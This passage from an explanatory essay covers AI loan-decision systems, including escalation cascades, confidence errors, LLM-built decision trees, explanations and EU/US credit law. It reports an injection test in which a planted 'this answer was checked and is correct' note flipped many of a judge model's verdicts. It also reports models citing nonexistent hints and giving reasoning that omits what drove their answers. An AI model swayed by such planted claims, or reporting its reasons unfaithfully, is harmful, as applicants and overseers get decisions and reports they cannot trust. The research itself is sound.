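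−0.02 − 1.645 × 0.14 / √100 ≈ −0.043.

The true loss could plausibly exceed four points, so they moved the threshold to 0.95. In simulations on the earlier benchmarks, thresholds chosen by the measured loss alone led to losses above the tolerance 40% to 50% of the time. With the pessimistic estimate and about 100 labelled pairs, this happened about 5% of the time.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models against four generative judges, and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the slow model in the cascades. On LLMBar, which tests whether an answer follows instructions, Perplexity's pplx-decider escalated 17% of items and matched Opus at 91.7%, for 21% of its cost. Jev escalated 10% and reached 90.7%. Both again escalated far more items on JudgeBench, and still fell short of Opus's 94.4%. Jev escalated 60% and reached 92.3%, while pplx-decider escalated 41% and reached 91.5%.

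A weak first stage saves little: Kev-4B, a small open-weight decision model, had to escalate 80% of LLMBar items to come within a point of Opus. On a third benchmark, Jev escalated none of the test items at the threshold chosen for it on a development sample. Subramanian concludes that setting a threshold takes a few hundred labelled cases from the task itself.

### Errors made with confidence

If the fast model is wrong but confident, the case never reaches the slow one. How often this happens depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is again the AUC, here the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Li and colleagues found an AUC of 0.88 for Jev on RewardBench and 0.73 on JudgeBench. Subramanian found AUCs of 0.71 to 0.90 for Jev and pplx-decider across five benchmarks, and 0.63 to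 0.81 for Kev-4B.

When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs. These mistakes were 19% and 11% of its errors, so a system that passed on every pair below 0.9 would have passed on most of its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than Jev on both benchmarks, but it made 53% and 68% of its errors with a confidence of at least 0.9.

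Writing style could mislead Jev even when its confidence was high. On pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborately written, 7.9% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% where the right answer was more elaborate. With a threshold of 0.99, the cascade would have matched GPT-6's accuracy on the misleading pairs, but only by escalating 76% of them. When Jev had to spot false claims in general responses without any reference text, its AUC was 0.498 and its average confidence was 0.91, and no threshold could have helped.

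People can also mislead a judge on purpose. Subramanian added a note to wrong answers saying that somebody had checked the answer and found it correct. The note reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49.0% of those of another decision model, Mercury-Decide, although every judge was instructed to ignore such claims. Five other decision models changed fewer than 5% of their correct verdicts, about as few as the four generative judges. A loan applicant could make a similar claim in a free-text field, and if the model then approved the loan with high confidence, nobody would look at the file again.

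Escalation also fails when both models make the same mistake. Of the 75 JudgeBench items Jev got wrong, GPT-6 also got 15 wrong. When Jev's confidence was 1, the models were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items, so escalating those items to GPT-6 would have changed almost nothing. A human check of the fact-checking items found that some of these shared errors were errors in the benchmark's labels.

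A cascade's confident errors go undetected unless somebody looks for them. After the live test, Li and colleagues had GPT-6 judge the accepted pairs as well. A bank could do the same for a random sample of its accepted files, and have employees check some of the files on which both models agree.

### Choosing a solver by its past results

A module that decides when to escalate can use more than the fast model's confidence. In SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), a design by Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, it also keeps a record of how well each solver has done in similar situations. The version from 2022 works as follows:

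1. The fast solver proposes an action and a confidence.
2. The module accepts the proposal if the system has enough experience of this situation, is doing about as well as usual, and the confidence is high enough.
3. Otherwise, it checks whether there is time to run the slow solver. It also estimates from past results how much better the slow solver's action would be.
4. It runs the slow solver if the expected gain, divided by the share of the remaining time it would use, is above a threshold.

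If the module has hardly ever used the slow solver in this situation, it skips the last two steps and chooses at random, which gives it results to learn from.

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), tested the design on finding a path through a grid. Each move cost 4 points, entering a forbidden cell or making a forbidden move cost 50, and reaching the goal earned 10. One move in ten went astray. The fast solver chose the move with the best past results, except for a set share of moves that it made at random. The slow solver weighed avoiding penalties against reaching the goal quickly, shifting its attention between the two many times before each move. The researchers ran 500 paths on each of ten grids. With 25% random moves in the fast solver, the averages per path were:

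| System | Time | Total reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 ms | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 235.8 ms | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 69.6 ms | −122 | 9.4 |

SOFAI mostly used the slow solver at first and shifted to the fast one as it gained experience. The earlier study suggests this worked because the fast solver could learn from the slow solver's good moves, whereas on its own it could learn only from its own poor ones. When the researchers made the fast solver completely random, SOFAI kept relying on the slow solver and did about as well as the slow solver alone. When they made the system more risk-averse, it used the slow solver for 34% of moves instead of 22%, and violations fell from 1.75 to 0.94 per path.

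The slow solver relied partly on learning, because the values it used came from a learning algorithm run on the same grid. The task also suits a system that learns from its own results, since SOFAI returned to the same few cells hundreds of times and received the reward immediately. In lending, a bank rarely sees the same loan file twice and may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

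### Reasoning once for many cases

Escalation requires new reasoning for each difficult case, but when many cases share a question, a system can reuse one piece of reasoning for all of them. In another of Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 solved each problem once and wrote a short reference answer. The decision models then only had to check whether each response's final answer matched the reference, rather than work out for themselves whether it was correct.

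On JudgeBench, 11 of the 14 decision models scored 90.3% to 93.4% with the reference and 69.1% to 84.6% without it. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% when it reasoned about each pair itself, and Opus scored 94.7%. The savings are largest when many responses share a reference. Picking the best of 16 answers to a problem cost half a cent with one reference and 16 calls to Jev, compared with 8.3 cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Jev chose correctly for 90.8% of problems, and GPT-5.6 did so for 91.2%.

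The method needs a question with one right answer. On RewardBench 2, where many questions have no single right answer, the reference lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%.

A comparison of two models of the same size suggests that small decision models mainly lack reasoning. Kev-4B and the language model Qwen3.5-4B share a base model. Without reasoning, Qwen did about as well on four of five benchmarks as Kev-4B did when it answered a checklist of questions about each response. With up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, Qwen scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, against 68.3% for Kev-4B with the checklist. But Qwen took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B. Given a reference answer from a larger model, Kev-4B scored 88.0%, so the larger model's reasoning helped it at least as much as Qwen's own reasoning helped Qwen. Training can also close part of the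 gap, since another decision model of about the same size scored 72.3% with the checklist.

### Decision trees built by a language model

Loan files don't share one answer that a model could look up, but the bank can apply the same rules to all of them. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-5 build a decision tree from a table of past cases. The model could write code to analyse the data, grow or cut branches, and test each version on held-back cases. It had up to 20 rounds, which took at most ten minutes and cost at most $0.30, about the price of 29 requests to Opus. The finished tree runs without a language model.

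The trees did better than conventionally built and tuned trees on 16 of 17 datasets, each with up to 2,500 cases, but usually did worse than opaque predictors. On the German credit data, the AUC was 0.717 for GPT-5's tree, 0.700 for the conventional tree and 0.788 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree program. A lender that wanted a single readable tree would lose a good deal of accuracy on this data.

The language model might have recognised these well-known datasets and remembered good answers. To test this, the researchers scrambled three of the tables so that the inputs no longer predicted the outcome, but left the descriptions unchanged. On one table, the AUC fell from 0.818 to 0.515, close to chance, so the model had been learning from the data.

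The model can also build in knowledge that is missing from past records. The researchers removed blood glucose from a diabetes dataset and told GPT-5 only that the measurement would be available later. Its tree did about as well as one built with the glucose data. A bank could use this approach for corrected entries by adding a yes-or-no field for "the bank caused this missed payment" and explaining it in the prompt. The model could then add a branch for the field to the tree, even though no past file contains it. An employee would have to check that branch, since the bank would have no data to test it on.

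GPT-5 also followed other instructions. When the researchers asked for predictions that moved only in the expected direction as certain inputs rose, its tree for a loan-default dataset had no violations and an AUC of 0.69. A boosted-tree program with the same constraints reached 0.71, and a conventional tree without them reached 0.57. Asking GPT-5 to reduce gender bias in another dataset narrowed the gap between men and women but lowered accuracy somewhat.

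A language model's general knowledge matters more when there are very few past cases. In *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote short rules such as "age ≥ 20" from the column names alone. An ordinary algorithm then used the labelled cases to find the rules that best separated the outcomes and arranged them into a tree. The model reviewed the decision at the end of each branch and could change it. In tests on eight datasets with two labelled cases per outcome, these trees averaged 75.3% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for logistic regression and 63.7% for conventional trees. The lead shrank with more data, and with 48 cases from a dataset of nursery-school applications, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 85.5% against 84.0%.

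A decision tree shows exactly which tests led to each decision, no matter who or what built it. If a language model built the tree, its notes on why it chose those tests are ordinary generated text, and may be no more faithful to how it actually chose them than any other chain of thought.

### Training a model to explain along a tree's path

*ReSS* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles, using a decision tree to teach a language model how to reason. The researchers first fitted a conventional tree. For each case the tree got right, they took the tests on the case's path, such as "age above 26.5", and asked GPT-4.1 to explain the outcome by following them. They then trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on these explanations. The trained model writes reasoning for every new case, so the bank would have to run it each time.

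On the German credit data, accuracy rose from 72.4% for the tree to 77.7% for the trained model. XGBoost scored 77.0%, but a 0.7-point difference means little with only 100 test cases in each of three splits. The clearest gain was on a diabetes dataset, from 76.6% to 85.7%. When the researchers replaced the input names in the training explanations with labels like "Feature A", the model did no better than the tree. The improvement therefore seems to come from GPT-4.1's knowledge of medicine and finance.

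To test faithfulness, the researchers hid inputs from the model. Accuracy fell sharply when they hid inputs mentioned in its reasoning, but hardly at all when they hid others. This is some evidence that the stated factors mattered. But in the training data, inputs outside the tree's path were sometimes marked "unknown", while inputs on the path never were. The model had therefore been trained to handle missing inputs only when they were off the path, which could account for part of the difference.

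### Having a solver derive the decision

A language model can also translate the case into formal facts and leave the derivation to a *solver*, a program that works out what follows from facts and rules. The solver then applies the bank's rules to the facts of the case.

Take the three lending rules from earlier, under which the bank refuses applicants with both high debt and recent arrears, and apply them to the file with the note about the bank's error. The language model might translate the file correctly, or it might record the error in a field that no rule uses:

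| | Correct translation | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 1 |
| Cause of missed payment | (none) | "bank error" |
| High debt? | Yes | Yes |
| Recent arrears? | No | Yes |
| Refusal follows from the rules? | No | Yes |

Every step in the right-hand column is valid, so the bank now has a formal derivation to support its decision, but it still refuses the applicant because of its own mistake.

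A solver can also check a decision that a language model has proposed, by adding the opposite of the decision to the facts and rules and looking for a contradiction. With the mistranslated facts, "do not refuse" contradicts rule 3, so the solver confirms the refusal. With the correct facts, neither "refuse" nor "do not refuse" leads to a contradiction, so the solver can report that the rules don't determine the decision. A *proof checker*, which verifies a derivation line by line, would also accept the mistaken refusal, because it doesn't check whether the facts are correct.

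Errors add up here too. A model that translates each fact correctly 98% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 18% of cases with ten facts. Yi and colleagues measured related errors in the reasoning of their trained models. Across five datasets, the models never cited a nonexistent input or misstated a value, but they were restating values from a table, which is easier than working out what a note implies for the count of missed payments. Between 0.2% and 1.8% of their steps contained a false comparison, such as calling a number higher than a limit when it was lower, which a solver would not do.

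The bank can reduce the risk by taking the numbers directly from its database and using the language model only for the note. It can also have the program turn each translated fact back into a sentence, such as "The customer missed one payment", for an employee to compare with the file. The rules need the same scrutiny, but only once per version, whereas every new file has new facts to check.

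## Giving reasons to people who use or face a decision

Several of the designs above leave the last check to an employee, who reads a system's output and decides whether to accept it. The applicant may also read the reasons to decide whether to object. Reasons help only if they make it easier to tell bad decisions from good ones, and in experiments they often haven't.

### Explaining a prediction

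In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had 300 people make 50 predictions each. Half judged whether defendants had reoffended within two years, and half whether people had a high income. For each task, a third of the participants saw only the facts of the case, a third also saw an AI system's prediction, and a third saw the facts, the prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a short rule naming a few facts that were enough to determine the system's prediction. After each case, participants learned whether they had been right.

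In the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, seeing its prediction made people more accurate. Adding the explanation made no statistically significant difference. In the reoffending task, the AI was right about 69% of the time and people without it were right 63.7% of the time. Neither the prediction nor the explanation significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI somewhat less often when it was wrong, but the explanation did not make them significantly better at rejecting its wrong predictions.

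Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI: ten who saw no explanations and four who did. The researchers planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit. They also note that, without the group that saw only predictions, they would have credited the explanations with an improvement that the predictions probably caused.

In earlier experiments, explanations helped people judge the fat content of food from photographs and spot fake hotel reviews. They did not help, and sometimes hurt, when people estimated house prices, incomes or the risk that a borrower would default. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may help only when the data are highly intuitive. It is easier to look for cheese in a photograph than to check whether a stranger's age and job imply a high income.

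### Showing people a language model's reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who could not easily check the answers themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong. The participants said whether they thought each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for each right judgement. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different:

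| Shown to participants | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

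In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the chain of thought accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, but accepted wrong ones just as often. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points.

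The study recommends giving arguments for and against. People who saw both accepted wrong answers about seven percentage points less often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference is also about seven points and chance could explain it. People in every group accepted roughly half the wrong answers.

The last column of the table shows how often participants thought the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The arguments for the answer scored highest, although a different model wrote them afterwards and could not have known how DeepSeek-R1 reached it. DeepSeek-R1's own chain scored lowest. When participants found a chain helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time. Their judgements were correct 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they found the chain unhelpful. A bank could therefore choose badly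 if it picked explanations by asking its staff which ones they found helpful.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues altered models' reasoning about moral dilemmas by leaving things out, adding contradictions and inventing details, then showed it to 800 people. Participants often trusted the flawed reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors, but hardly changed how much they said they trusted the model. A loan officer who already doubts an applicant might likewise accept a poor argument for refusing the loan.

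### When a reason saves work

A stated reason is useful if it lets the reader find an error with less work than redoing the decision. If the bank's employees had to redo every decision to find the errors, the bank would not need the system. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone, because explanations rarely make the AI's answer easier to verify.

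Suppose the bank's system is wrong on 10 of every 100 files, and an employee needs 20 minutes to assess a file from scratch. Redoing all 100 takes 2,000 minutes, or 200 minutes for each error found. If each file comes with a short reason that takes 2 minutes to check, and the checks expose six of the errors, the employee spends 200 minutes checking and 120 minutes redoing those six files, or about 53 minutes per error. If each file instead comes with a long chain of thought that takes 15 minutes to read, and reading all 100 exposes only one error, finding and redoing that file takes 1,520 minutes. The employee would do better to ignore the chains of thought and redo some of the files.

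A reason can expose an error only if it includes the fact or step that is wrong. In the loan case, the employee can compare "one missed payment" with the note in the file and find the error, but can't do this with "high overall risk."

Applicants can often check a reason even more easily, because they know their own affairs. This applicant would immediately recognise the missed payment as the bank's mistake. The experiments above used exam problems, moral dilemmas and strangers' records, so they may underestimate how much reasons help the people a decision is about.

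### European law

Two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cover decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Article 22 allows them only in certain cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, and generally lets the person demand human review and contest the result. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

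In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency that only calculates a score is itself making an automated decision under these rules if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided the duty to explain because the lender made the final decision, and the lender might not have known how the agency had calculated the score.

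The Court's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025) explained what people can ask for. An automated assessment had found a customer too unreliable for a phone contract, and the credit agency refused to explain, partly to protect its trade secrets. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, summarises the ruling. The agency had to explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles" that had actually produced the result. The Court added that a mathematical formula alone is not enough, but telling people how much different data about them would have changed the outcome may be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

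Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. People seriously affected by a decision based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). Assessing loan applications is one such high-risk use (Euronews, 2025). Unlike the two GDPR articles, Article 86 also covers decisions that a loan officer makes after considering the system's output. It applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, which an article by AlgoSoc argues may limit its practical effect.

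It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and a consumer manual on the website of Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had given that date for this right. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were not ready. Only one had appeared by October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date. The regulation did not change Article 86, but the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

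Some systems may remain outside Article 86 for longer. The amended Act covers the operator of a high-risk system already in use before the postponed date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means a private bank could introduce a credit model in 2027, leave its design unchanged and never owe an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR would still apply if the model decided alone. The July regulation left GDPR Articles 15 and 22 unchanged, but the European Commission had separately proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 so that companies could automate a decision about a contract even where a person could make it.

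### US law

American lenders have a more specific duty, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. The lender can't just state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counts against the applicant.

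In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that this duty has no exception for complicated models. If a lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a model's decisions, it may not use the model to refuse credit.

### The reasons each system could give

**A linear score.** The formula used earlier put the applicant's default probability at 0.27, above the cut-off of 0.167. From the formula, the bank can calculate that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had no missed payment, a debt ratio below about 0.30, or an income above about 60,500. This is the kind of information that the EU Court suggested might be enough.

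For a US notice, the bank has to pick the principal reasons. The commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways of doing this. The lender can compare the applicant on each factor with the average applicant, or with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed have an average debt ratio of 0.33, 0.7 missed payments and an income of 31,000. The two methods then attribute these amounts of the applicant's log-odds to each factor:

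| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Debt ratio | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Income | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The missed payment ranks first under one method, while under the other the debt ratio ranks first and income counts for almost nothing. A notice that gives both the debt ratio and the missed payment would be true under either method. The record of the missed payment is false, but it is still a true reason for the refusal, and stating it gives the applicant the chance to correct it.

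A rule derivation shows that, under the three lending rules, the bank refuses the applicant because the debt ratio is above 0.40 and the file shows a missed payment. Both conditions are necessary for the refusal, so the bank can state that removing either would have prevented it, without having to choose a comparison group. If a language model translated the file, the derivation would also show the facts the model entered, so the applicant could spot the missed payment among them. The derivation would not explain why the limit is 0.40, but US law doesn't require that.

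If the only rule compares a default probability with the cut-off, the derivation doesn't meet the US requirement, because it shows only that the applicant failed to reach a required score. The bank would have to get the reasons for its decision from the predictor.

A chain of thought is the easiest record to turn into a letter, because its reasons are already in words. But those reasons can leave out something that influenced the answer, as in the earlier postcode example. If the bank copied the debt ratio from one of those chains into its notice, it would state a real influence but could omit a more important one, and Regulation B does not allow a lender to leave out a principal reason.

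Requiring the model to list everything that influenced it would not solve this, because the resulting notice could give the applicant reasons that played no part in the decision. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, planted hints in questions given to 11 models across more than 9,000 tests. The models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted. When required to report hints, they did so, but they also reported hints that did not exist, and their answers became less accurate.

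The bank could rerun the file with different facts, but it would learn only how often the system refuses each version. In the postcode example, lowering the debt ratio to 0.30 reduced refusals from 70% to 40% of runs. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant this, but it would also have to admit that the same file might have been approved on another run.

Jev, a decision model, returns a number without reasons, so the bank has to look for them by changing the file and seeing how the number changes. In the earlier test, the version with no missed payment scored below the cut-off, so the bank can truthfully say it would have approved that version. To give all the principal reasons, the bank would also have to vary the debt ratio, the income and anything in the text that might matter, and it could still miss a reason.

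The bank can avoid most of this difficulty if Jev only interprets the note and the linear formula calculates the risk. The reasons for a refusal then come from the formula, and the bank can report Jev's reading of the note as a finding of fact, which the applicant can dispute by pointing to the note.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

*The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that the explanations companies can produce for opaque models often do not serve the purposes for which lawmakers demand them. These post-hoc explanations come from a separate method, such as SHAP or LIME, applied after the decision.

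The first purpose of giving reasons is to guide what people do next. A decision can have more than one post-hoc explanation, so two methods can give the same applicant different advice. Even a single explanation can mislead, as the SHAP values for the missed payment could in the earlier example.

The second purpose is to reveal the actual reasons for a decision. Babic and Cohen call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" because they are made to fit the output and may miss what led to it. The third purpose is to support judgements of blame. Whether the applicant is right to resent the bank depends on whether it refused the loan because of debt or because of a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. A post-hoc explanation may not give the real reason, so the applicant cannot use it to tell which.

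Babic and Cohen recommend models that people can read directly, such as linear formulas and small decision trees. Rudin recommends the same but doubts that such models are usually less accurate. Babic and Cohen accept that they sometimes will be, in medicine for example, and want lawmakers to choose openly between readability and accuracy instead of settling for what they call "fool's gold".

BEUC defends the right to explanation because consumers need it to use their other rights. Consumers who don't know why a company refused them can't tell whether it used wrong data or discriminated against them, so they can't decide whether to complain. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that a right to correction requires being able to see the errors. BEUC also expects companies to avoid unfair criteria if they know they must disclose them. It wants companies to explain significant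 decisions without waiting for a request, and to give their reasons whenever they refuse to explain.

When Babic and Cohen wrote, legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling has since confirmed that it does, but not that companies can always give honest explanations. Babic and Cohen's objection is most serious where any plausible account satisfies the law. Where the law requires a lender to give the factors it actually considered, as in the US, a false explanation is illegal. The difficulty of explaining an opaque model is then a reason to use a different model rather than to take away the applicant's right to an explanation.

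Reruns also answer part of the objection. By rerunning even an opaque model, the bank can establish that it would have approved the same file without the missed payment. This holds however the model works inside, as long as the model gives the same output each time, and it is all this applicant needs to get the decision reversed. Reruns are less useful as a guide to future applications, because the bank may have changed its formula by the time an applicant gets their debt ratio down to 0.29 and applies again a year later.

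Individual explanations are also a weak defence against discrimination. A loan applicant who learns that a missed payment led to the refusal can't see that the bank approved people with the same record from other postcodes. Finding that out requires access to many applicants' files, or permission to run the model on altered ones. Under the amended AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a company's documentation about a high-risk system through the market regulator. BEUC proposes that consumers ask for an explanation and then complain to that regulator if the answer suggests a breach. Such a complaint could give the authorities a reason to look at other applicants' files.
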